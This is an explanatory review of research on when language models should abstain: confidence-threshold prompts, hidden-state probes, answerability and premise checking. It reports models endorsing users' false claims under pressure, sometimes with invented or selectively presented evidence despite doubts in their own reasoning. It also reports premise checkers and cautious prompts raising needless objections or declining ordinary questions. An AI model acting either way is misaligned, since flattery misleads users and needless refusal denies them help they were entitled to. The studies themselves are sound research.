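The researchers tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them about little-known subjects. After each "I don't know", the model also had to give its best guess, which showed whether it would have been right. The table compares several versions of the prompt on GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning. All but the first ask for a confidence score and permit "I don't know". The last two columns are shares of all questions, calculated from the published error and coverage rates.

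| Prompt | Threshold | Coverage | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | – | 96.5% | 46.0% | 50.5% |
| No penalty, no reward | 0% | 87.8% | 44.3% | 43.5% |
| Error costs 1 point | 50% | 84.8% | 43.6% | 41.2% |
| Abstention earns 0.4 | 40% | 76.4% | 41.9% | 34.5% |
| Both | 70% | 68.9% | 40.1% | 28.8% |
| Both, plus the five principles | 70% | 56.4% | 36.4% | 20.0% |

The full prompt removed about 30 wrong answers and about 10 correct ones per 100 questions, compared with the bare question. GPT-5 mini abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. This is a large effect for a change that needs no training and no access to the model's internals.

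Rewarding abstention worked much better than penalising errors. Compared with the prompt that did neither, the penalty removed 2.3 wrong answers per 100 questions and the reward removed 9. Yet the penalty implies a higher threshold for answering, so it should have produced more abstentions. The reward may have worked better because announcing it draws attention to "I don't know" as a reply, whereas a penalty only makes answering less attractive. If so, the two equivalent scoring systems derived earlier would have different effects in practice, and benchmark designers would do better to award points for abstaining than to deduct them for errors.

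The size of the stated rewards and penalties mattered much less than it should have. With no penalty for errors, raising the reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the confidence threshold for answering from 20% to 80%, but the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell only from 76.7% to 73.7%. When Zong and colleagues kept the reward at 0.4 and raised the penalty from 1 point to 100, the threshold rose from 70% to above 99%, but the share answered stayed at 69%. They also offered 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a correct answer, so abstaining always scored higher. The published rates imply that GPT-5 mini still answered about 43% of the questions. Other experiments have also found that stated penalties hardly change what models do.

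These results suggest that GPT-5 mini treated the payoffs as a general hint to be careful and did not calculate a threshold from them. The five principles, which contain no numbers, removed almost 9 more wrong answers per 100 questions. They also had the largest effect of any part of the prompt on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B. A developer can still use such a prompt to make a model more cautious, but would have to measure how cautious it becomes, because the numbers in the prompt do not determine that.

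Asking for a confidence score kept models from declining too many questions. Without that request, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25%. Models also answered few questions when simply told to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know. Under that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%.

A simpler method can match the full prompt on some models. Zong and colleagues asked for a confidence score without any payoffs or principles, then kept enough of the highest-scoring answers to match the full prompt's coverage. For GPT-5 mini, 32.3% of the kept answers were wrong, compared with 35.5% for the full prompt. The full prompt did slightly better on Gemini (32.2% against 33.0%) and clearly better on Llama (51.5% against 57.1%). The paper reports an average improvement of 28.7% in how well abstentions matched likely errors, but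 most of it comes from Llama, the weakest of the three models.

The full prompt did little to reduce the error rate on harder questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, 87.3% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong with the bare question and 87.1% with the full prompt, even though it answered only 74% of the questions with the full prompt. It abstained on 28% of the questions it would have got wrong and 17% of those it would have got right, a much smaller gap than on PopQA. Keeping the 74% of answers with the highest stated confidence did somewhat better, with 84.6% wrong, so the model's stated confidence carried a little information that the full prompt did not capture.

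### Offering an abstention option in medicine

Medicine is an obvious place to want more abstention. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether listing abstention among the answers to a multiple-choice question is enough to make models abstain. They used questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private clinical set. The questions came in four versions, with or without an option to abstain and with or without the details needed to reach the answer. GPT-4.1-mini identified and removed those details.

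Adding the option to abstain increased the models' measured uncertainty far more than removing the details did. The measure was the number of answer options a model had to keep for the correct one to be among them 90% of the time. An extra option can raise that number by itself, so part of the increase may be an artefact. Models abstained most when they had the option to abstain and lacked the details. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to how often they abstained, and Qwen models abstained slightly less with their reasoning mode on.

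The researchers also asked annotators to judge a sample of the questions with missing details, and the annotators thought abstaining was right in 77.55% of cases. They agreed with 71.43% of the model's abstentions (precision), but the model abstained in only 13.16% of the cases where they thought it should (recall). Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily but often answers when it should not.

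The second half of that conclusion is sound, but the first is doubtful. All three percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention, in which the model abstained on seven and was right to do so on five. A model that abstained on seven questions at random would have been right on five or six of them. The sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that the model could tell which questions lacked essential information. The prompt also set no penalty for errors, so the experiment tested the effect of allowing the model to abstain without giving it an incentive to do so.

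## The case for reading the model's internal signals before it answers

A prompt that sets a confidence threshold relies on the model to act on its own confidence, which GPT-4o did only loosely in Kumaran's experiment. Software could instead read signs of a likely error from the model's hidden states and decide whether the model should answer. The argument for this approach is that a model must retrieve a fact from its weights before stating it, so a failed retrieval should leave traces before the first word of the answer. Screening at this point also takes little compute, because the system doesn't have to generate an answer before rejecting it.

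### P(IK), the probability that "I know"

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) gave a 52-billion-parameter model an extra output to estimate, before it answers, whether it knows the answer. They called this estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know". To train it, they had the model answer each TriviaQA question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the ideal P(IK) was 67%. Training adjusted the whole model as well as the new output.

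On new TriviaQA questions, P(IK) separated those the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong with an AUROC of 0.864. P(IK) also changed with the text in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. They had not trained P(IK) on questions with articles.

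P(IK) did worse on other kinds of tasks. When trained only on TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.606 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training raised its AUROC to 0.853 on LAMBADA and 0.752 on GSM8K.

### How to build a probe

Most later researchers leave the model unchanged and train a probe, a small classifier that reads its hidden states. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use one of the simplest methods:

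1. Run thousands of questions through the model and save the hidden state at each question's last token, when the model has processed the whole question.
2. Let the model answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Average the hidden states of the questions it got right, and separately those of the questions it got wrong.
4. Score new questions by whether their hidden states lie closer to the first average or the second, and compare the scores with the model's actual results.

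If R is the average for right answers, W the average for wrong ones and M the point halfway between them, the score for a hidden state h is

score = (h − M) · (R − W) ÷ |R − W|

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose R is (3, 1) and W is (1, 1), so M is (2, 1). A new question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, which predicts a right answer because it is positive. The second number doesn't affect the score because it is the same in both averages.

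Each layer of the model produces its own hidden state, and the best layer to probe usually lies between the middle and the end. Training the probe takes less than three minutes on an ordinary processor once the hidden states are available. A probe trained on 160 questions worked well, and one trained on 2,560 performed the same as one trained on the full set of about 48,500.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also looked at the most extreme scores when Mistral 7B gave people's birth years. Among the questions it answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Questions to which it replied "I don't know" tended to score very low. The question about A. A. Milne also scored high, but the model answered 1892 instead of 1882, so a question can score high even when the answer is close but wrong.

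### The first demonstrations

Two studies from 2024 showed that such probes work on many tasks and models. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama2-7B on 15 types of task, including translation and summarisation, using more than 700 datasets. A small neural network that read the last token's hidden state predicted hallucinations with an average accuracy of 84.32%. It was less accurate on dialogue (74.2%) and translation (76.9%) than on converting numbers (96%). Asking Llama2 whether it could answer accurately helped little, because it nearly always said yes. The probe took 0.05 seconds per question, while writing an answer of up to 50 tokens took 3.37 seconds.

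The 84% figure probably overstates how well the probe would do in practice. Ji and colleagues labelled an answer only when three automatic measures agreed. That seems to leave out the doubtful cases, which would be the hardest to predict.

*FactCheckmate* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) trained probes for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers so that guessing would be 50% accurate. On Natural Questions, the probes were 70% to 79% accurate, and still 66% to 75% accurate without the question's last three tokens. This suggests that much of the signal comes from the question's general subject and not from a completed search for the fact.

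When FactCheckmate predicts an error, a second network alters the last hidden state to push the model towards a better answer. The paper reports answers that are "34.4% more factual". That figure is the gap between how often GPT-4o preferred the altered model's answer and how often it preferred the original's, so it does not mean errors fell by a third. The system added about 1.2% to the running time.

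### Internal Confidence

These probes need questions with known answers for training. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Confidence, a method that doesn't need them. The prompt asks the model whether it can answer the question accurately, "Yes" or "No". The software then calculates how strongly the model leans towards "Yes" at many points in its computation, without having it write a reply.

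Every language model already has a matrix that turns its final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues apply this matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers and tokens too. At each point they keep only the scores for "Yes" and "No":

P(Yes) = e^(score of Yes) ÷ (e^(score of Yes) + e^(score of No))

They then take a weighted average over all layers and tokens:

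Internal Confidence = sum of (token weight × layer weight × P(Yes) at that token and layer)

The weight of a layer that is d steps before the last one is

e^(−αd²) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all layers)

The token weights follow the same rule, counting back from the last token. With α = 1, the value used throughout the paper, the last layer gets about 72% of the weight, the one before it 27%, and all the others about 1%. So the four values of P(Yes) from the last two tokens and the last two layers get about 97% of the total weight. The method needs no training because the matrix comes with the model and the weights are fixed in advance. The model also doesn't have to generate an answer, because one pass over the prompt produces all the hidden states.

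The table shows its AUROC on trivia, science questions (SciQ) and maths problems. The last column is the average when the method uses only P(Yes) from the last token and layer.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K | Average | Last P(Yes) only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.8B | 0.647 | 0.607 | 0.539 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Llama-8B | 0.687 | 0.581 | 0.657 | 0.642 | 0.555 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.609 |

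These scores are better than guessing but well below what trained probes achieve on trivia. Averaging over several points helped the two larger models and made no difference to Phi. The scores can also be badly calibrated. For Qwen-14B on TriviaQA, they differed from actual accuracy by an average of 26.5 percentage points, so a developer would still need some questions with known answers to decide what score is too low.

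The method's main advantage is speed. On GSM8K with Qwen-14B it took 0.3 seconds per question, compared with 10 to 181 seconds for eight methods that judge a written answer. Only one of those eight had a higher AUROC (0.685), and it took 25 seconds. The time difference would be smaller for short factual answers, which take less time to write.

Chen and colleagues suggest using the score to decide which questions get more resources. In one experiment, Phi-3.8B answered TriviaQA questions directly when its score was above a threshold and received web search results when it was below. In another, Phi passed low-scoring questions to Llama-8B. Both systems avoided some of the extra work at certain thresholds without losing accuracy. A false alarm in such a system leads to an unnecessary search, whereas a system that abstains would withhold a correct answer.

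### Predicting the share of wrong answers

A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so a label based on one answer can be misleading when used to train a probe. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability to a person's true birthday and 5% to each of 18 wrong dates. If the label is based on the model's most likely answer, the question is labeled "right", although 90% of randomly sampled answers would be wrong.

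In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) therefore train their probe to predict the share of wrong answers among 10 samples. They prove that this share, which they call a soft target, has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of the true error rate. Even so, if the true rate is 30%, a share based on 10 samples will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. The soft target resembles the labels for P(IK), which used 30 samples. A system that always picks the most likely token would give the true birthday every time, so the soft target would overstate its risk.

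Their probe also reads the whole question instead of relying on the last token. It learns a vector q and compares it with the hidden state hⱼ of each token:

weight of token j = e^(q · hⱼ) ÷ (sum of e^(q · hₖ) over all tokens k)

If the products q · hⱼ for three tokens are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 79%, 11% and 11%. The probe adds up the hidden states in these proportions and turns the result into a risk between 0 and 1. Training adjusts q so that the most informative tokens, perhaps those of a person's name, get the most weight.

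The table gives AUROC averaged over five models with at most 9 billion parameters, calculated from the published results.

| Method | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Asking the model for its confidence | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Linear probe (all tokens weighted equally) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Attention probe | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
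| Attention probe with soft targets | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| The same, after reading the model's answer too | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement came from weighting the tokens, and soft targets added 2 or 3 points. The comparison may overstate the attention probe's advantage, since the linear probe used the last layer and Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that middle layers are often more informative. For two of the five models, the percentage scores on HotpotQA with and without soft targets are identical to two decimal places, which would be a strange coincidence for separately trained probes.

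On Natural Questions, waiting for the answer barely improved the prediction. This is good evidence that signs of an error appear early, at least for short factual answers. On HotpotQA, where questions combine several facts, the answer added a lot of information.

### Recognising a name

A probe shows that a signal exists but not whether the model uses it. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) investigated this by studying how Gemma 2 models respond to names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. The paper counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

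The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a small number of active "features" that often have recognisable meanings. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One unknown-name feature responded to a made-up player called Wilson Brown and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The features separated known from unknown names across all four types of name, most clearly in the middle layers.

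The researchers then changed the features' strength while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse to answer nearly all of them. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were large, about twice the size of the hidden state, though the researchers used random features of the same strength as a control.

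The unknown-name feature also weakens some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. These heads normally carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. So recognizing a name affects both whether the model refuses to answer and whether it can recall facts about that name.

A model can recognise a person's name without having stored a particular fact about that person. For example, a model trained on a lot of Adam Kalai's research could treat his name as known and still not have his birthday stored. This may be one reason models generate false details about real people.

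### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why models answer questions that they have internal signs of being unable to answer. They measured a model's inclination just before its first word:

margin = score of the most likely token that starts an answer − score of the most likely token that starts an abstention

A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what models went on to do in 97.6% of cases. Across three datasets and ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. Yet it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the information inside the models often wasn't enough to prevent an answer.

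To find the components responsible, the researchers gave every attention head and every MLP (the other main type of component in a layer) a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (on). They first set the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed all the dials towards 1 in one run and towards 0 in another. Components that stayed on despite the push to 0 promote answering, and those that stayed off despite the push to 1 promote abstention. Together they form a "circuit" that contained a median of 5.2% of the model's components.

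The components that promote answering mostly come before those that promote abstention. The margin in favor of answering typically rose over the first 80% of the layers, even when the model went on to abstain, and fell only near the end. Nguyen and colleagues increased the output of the abstention components to up to triple its original level. This reduced wrongful answers from 29.6% of unanswerable questions to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% of answerable questions to 41.5%. The models became more cautious in general but no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

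Reading the circuit worked better than amplifying it. A small classifier trained on the components' outputs was 81.4% accurate at deciding whether to answer, 12.2 points better than using the sign of the margin, and it reduced wrongful abstentions to 12.7%. Much of that gain could come from training a classifier rather than from using the circuit. HaMI, an existing detector trained on full hidden states, averaged 79.2%, so the circuit seems to add about two points.

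The study covers questions that nobody could answer from the information given, but not wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a false birthday.

### Self-knowledge or difficulty

A probe can predict errors without measuring anything specific to the model. If most models get obscure history questions wrong, a probe that detects obscure history questions will do well. Kadavath and colleagues checked for this with two models with the same design but different training data. On questions that only one of the two got right, each model's P(IK) was higher for the questions it got right than for those the other got right, but only slightly (46% against 41% for the first model, and 48% against 41% for the second). P(IK) captured some self-knowledge, but most of what it measured was common to both models.

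Alnuhait and colleagues ruled out question difficulty too quickly. They trained a FactCheckmate probe on Llama-2-7B's word vectors before the first layer had processed them. The probe was right only 52.3% of the time on medical questions, and they concluded that question difficulty plays no part. But unprocessed word vectors poorly represent the meaning of a whole question. A fairer test would use a separate model that can represent that meaning but has no information about the model under test.

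In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) gave each question to a small text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which stores very few facts, and trained a classifier on its output to predict Llama-3-8B's errors. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. They then removed two shortcuts by leaving out yes-or-no questions, which are easier to guess, and by testing on subjects absent from the training data.

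| Questions | Text encoder | Probe on Llama's hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA, no yes-or-no questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, both changes | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

On the original ParaRel questions, the text alone accounts for more than four-fifths of the probe's advantage over guessing. When the shortcuts were removed, the probe's scores fell, but its lead over the text encoder grew. So published scores overstate how much a probe learns about the model, though a smaller part of its advantage appears to come from the model itself. Even that part may partly reflect how hard the questions are, because a stronger text encoder might detect signs of difficulty that this small one missed.

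Two papers reach different results on reasoning tasks. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions from a set of premises. Before the model answered, four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted errors on new kinds of problem better than any probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that features of the question did about as well as hidden states when comparing different questions. Hidden states could still help tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, where difficulty is identical. That probe used the first tokens of the reply as well as the question. Among replies that had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens, its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier given the same text. Only 45 of those 412 replies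 were wrong, so the estimate is imprecise.

### New subjects and new tasks

A signal of self-knowledge should carry over to new subjects better than a list of difficult topics. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe on TriviaQA and tested it on five other question sets. They compared it with the models' stated confidence and with a predictor that used only OpenAI's text embeddings (vectors that represent the question's meaning). The table shows the average AUROC over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, calculated from their results.

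| Test questions | Probe | Text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA itself, reading the text worked slightly better than reading the model's hidden states with a probe. On new factual subjects the probe did clearly better, which is the best evidence in these studies that it detects more than the topic. It may be detecting how familiar a name is to the model, which would explain why it works for both cities and people.

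No method worked on GSM8K. The researchers suggest that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently, but the probe did well on simple sums. A more likely explanation is that GSM8K problems take several steps, and the model can make a mistake at a step it hasn't reached when it finishes reading the question.

Probes transfer even less well between types of task. Ji's probe was 82.6% accurate on question answering when trained on that task, but only 37.5% accurate, worse than a coin toss, when trained on translation. A developer should therefore train a probe on questions like those users will ask and retest it when the subject changes.

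### When the model's internals are closed

Anyone who runs an open model can read its hidden states, but companies that sell access to closed models generally do not provide them. These companies could run a probe themselves and return the score with each answer. Otherwise, developers have to use a substitute.

One option for a closed model is a text-only predictor such as HalluciBot. The TriviaQA results suggest that such a predictor can match a probe as long as the questions resemble its training data. Another option is to run an open model alongside the closed one and read the open model's hidden states. When Ji and colleagues used Mistral-7B's hidden states to predict Llama2-7B's errors on question answering, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 81.0%. This result weakens the claim that probes measure self-knowledge, but it is useful to anyone who can't read a model's own hidden states. However,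 the two models are similar in size and design, and a small open model may be worse at predicting the errors of a much larger one.

Some services return the probabilities of the tokens a model writes, which Kumaran's experiment with GPT-4o required. Seo and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to answer in one word and used the probabilities for the first token of its answer as a confidence score. This score had an AUROC of 0.74 on HotpotQA without yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.73 for the probe, and 0.73 on new subjects in ParaRel, compared with 0.70. The model has to generate the first token of its answer, but the system can withhold it from the user.

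## The case for checking whether the question can be answered

A probe or a confidence threshold helps a system judge whether a model is likely to answer correctly, but some questions have no correct answer. For example, if a model is asked "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?", any year it names will be wrong, however good its recall, because Goethe was born 180 years before Frank. On this view, a system should check the question for faults before looking for an answer, because the right response depends on the fault.

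A question may be unanswerable because it contains a false premise (an untrue assumption), because nobody knows the answer, or because a necessary detail is missing. Ambiguous questions have more than one reasonable reading.

| Fault | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" | Point out that leopards don't have wings |
| No known answer | "Who will win the 2050 World Cup?" | Say that nobody knows |
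| Missing detail | "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" | Ask what the dog weighs |
| Ambiguity | "What state was the man that Atchison County was named after from?" | Ask whether the user means his birthplace or the state he represented, or answer both |

"I don't know" would be a poor reply to most of these. It would leave the first user's mistake uncorrected and wouldn't tell the dog's owner what information to add. The wording features that Watson and colleagues studied can help spot a vague question, but they can't show whether a premise is true.

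### How a confident asker changes the answer

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested how models respond to claims that the asker takes for granted. The researchers collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, and turned each into five queries that presuppose it with increasing strength. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile (it lies to the west). The table shows how often models correctly disagreed with false claims.

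| Level | What the asker does | GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Asks whether the claim is true | 78.8% | 82.9% | 84.0% |
| Mild | Has heard that it is true and asks for more | 68.7% | 77.7% | 79.2% |
| Unequivocal | Calls it widely accepted and asks for evidence | 63.4% | 74.6% | 76.4% |
| Writing request | Asks for help with an article confirming it | 50.2% | 62.2% | 70.3% |
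| Writing demand | Orders a report confirming it | 29.6% | 45.3% | 58.8% |

On true claims, accuracy rose instead between the neutral level and the most demanding one, from 63.8% to 81.2% for GPT-OSS 20B and from 80.3% to 91.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. The models were agreeing more with whatever the asker asserted. Across all claims, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy therefore fell less steeply, from 70.6% to 54.5%.

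The last two levels change the task as well as the asker's tone. A model told to write a report confirming a claim may follow the instruction as it would if asked to argue one side of a debate. The first three levels are a cleaner test of how the asker's confidence affects the answer. Across those levels, GPT-OSS 20B lost about 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning lost about 8. The further losses at the last two levels still matter, because people ask chatbots to write articles based on things they wrongly believe.

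Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning was the most accurate model, at 78.9%, compared with 76.8% without it. On false claims, reasoning improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 1 point at the neutral level but by more than 13 points at the highest-pressure level, where the asker demanded a report. Even so, every model failed to challenge at least 37% of false claims at that level.

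Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. In 57% of these cases, the written reasoning contained doubts about the claim, but the reply endorsed it. In 43%, the model presented evidence selectively or misrepresented it. About 12% of the replies contained invented evidence, almost always in response to a request or demand for a written piece.

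### Reasoning training and missing information

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Meta, is the broadest test of whether models notice that a question has no definite answer. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions. Besides questions with false premises, missing details, unclear intentions or unknown answers, it includes subjective questions and questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained. The researchers created some of the unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems.

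Abstention here includes correcting a premise, asking for clarification and answering each possible reading of the question, as well as saying "I don't know". A language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

Model size made almost no difference to recall. Llama 3.1 averaged 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. But training models to reason lowered recall considerably. The table compares two ordinary models with versions that developers had trained further to reason.

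| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |

On average, reasoning training lowered recall by 24 percentage points but made the models better at answerable questions. The reasoning versions often made up the missing information and then solved the resulting problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and got worse on another.

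OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, so reasoning models vary in how often they abstain. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and two pairs are a narrow basis for conclusions about reasoning training in general.

This result seems to conflict with the benefit Sathyanathan and colleagues found. One difference is that they mostly switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after extra training. The type of question may also matter, because reasoning can help a model recall a fact that contradicts a false premise but can't provide a fact the model was never given, such as a particular dog's weight.

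In both studies, the reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Nguyen and colleagues also found that models tend to answer many questions despite internal signs that they can't.

Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt that describes when a model should not give a direct answer. The prompt increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, and the share of abstentions that were appropriate did not fall significantly. They recommend it as a practical aid but doubt that it fixes the models' underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

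### Invented details in clinical cases

A false premise can also be a background detail in a question. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Doctors checked the cases. The inventions included a blood test for "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*). One model described the non-existent Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea.

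The researchers gave the cases to six models and counted a reply as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail. They then repeated the test with a mitigating prompt. The prompt was a one-line caution that the information provided might be inaccurate, according to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai.

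| | Standard prompt | With the caution |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best model | 53% | 23% |

One line of text therefore prevented a third of the errors on average and more than half of GPT-4o's. Setting the temperature to zero didn't significantly reduce the errors. This setting makes a model more consistent by having it always choose its most likely next token, but the model can still accept a disease that doesn't exist.

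Every case contained an invented detail, so a model that questioned everything would have scored perfectly. The experiment could not show how often the caution leads a model to reject a real but rare disease, an error that could also harm a patient. Researchers need to include ordinary questions to measure how often this error occurs.

### How premise checking works

A general caution leaves the model to find the false detail on its own. Premise checking divides the work into steps, usually with a separate prompt for each:

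1. Extract the assumptions. For the question about Anne Frank, the main one is that she gave birth to Goethe.
2. Verify each assumption, using the model's stored knowledge, supplied passages or a web search. This one is false.
3. If any assumption is false, tell the model which one and instruct it to correct the user. If all are true, tell it to answer normally.

Some versions first turn the question into a statement, which can make a hidden assumption easier to see. For example, a search query that asks where the Titanic was built and adds "Southampton" becomes the claim that the ship was built in Southampton. The system can then check this claim and find that the ship was built in Belfast. Another version uses less compute by asking the model only whether the question contains a false assumption, without listing the assumptions first.

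Searching for evidence carries a risk, because the evidence may be wrong. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions saying that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of eight models, all but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. In most of the models, the note did more damage than the same wrong answer from a user who claimed to be an expert. A premise checker that relies on a bad web page could therefore confirm the user's mistake.

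### The harm to ordinary questions

Premise checkers usually score well in tests because many of the tests consist largely of questions with false premises. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) also measured how the checks affect ordinary questions. They tested Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models on four benchmarks: questions about cancer (Cancer-Myth), real search queries ((QA)²), questions from a Reddit forum (CREPE), and questions built from a database by swapping names (Syn-QA², the source of the Anne Frank example).

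A language model scored each reply from 1 to 5. On a question with a false premise, 5 meant a clear and correct explanation of the mistake. On an ordinary question, 5 meant answering without raising a needless objection. To estimate how common false premises are in practice, the researchers labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found one in about 13% of them. The overall score is therefore

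0.13 × average score on false premises + 0.87 × average score on ordinary questions

By this measure, Wang and colleagues found that simply answering the question worked best. The table shows why, with results for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth without supplied passages. The averages are calculated from the published score distributions.

| Method | False premises | Ordinary questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
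| Answer directly | 2.2 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Ask once whether the question has a false premise | 4.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Extract and verify each premise | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| System prompt tuned on false premises only | 4.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| System prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 3.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The single check caught nearly every false premise, but it also flagged almost every ordinary question. Its results were unstable, since the same check flagged hardly any ordinary questions and missed most of the false premises when Gemini could search the web.

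The prompts in the last two rows came from a program that repeatedly rewrites a system prompt, tests it on sample questions and keeps the best versions. When the samples included ordinary questions, the resulting prompt matched direct answering overall and caught more false premises. Much of the harm on this benchmark therefore came from tuning on false premises alone. But the same approach did worse than direct answering on CREPE, so tuning on both kinds of question does not reliably prevent the harm.

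To find out which step was failing, the researchers skipped the extraction and gave the models correctly written assumptions to verify.

| Model and evidence | Cancer-Myth: false rejected | Cancer-Myth: true accepted | Syn-QA²: false rejected | Syn-QA²: true accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
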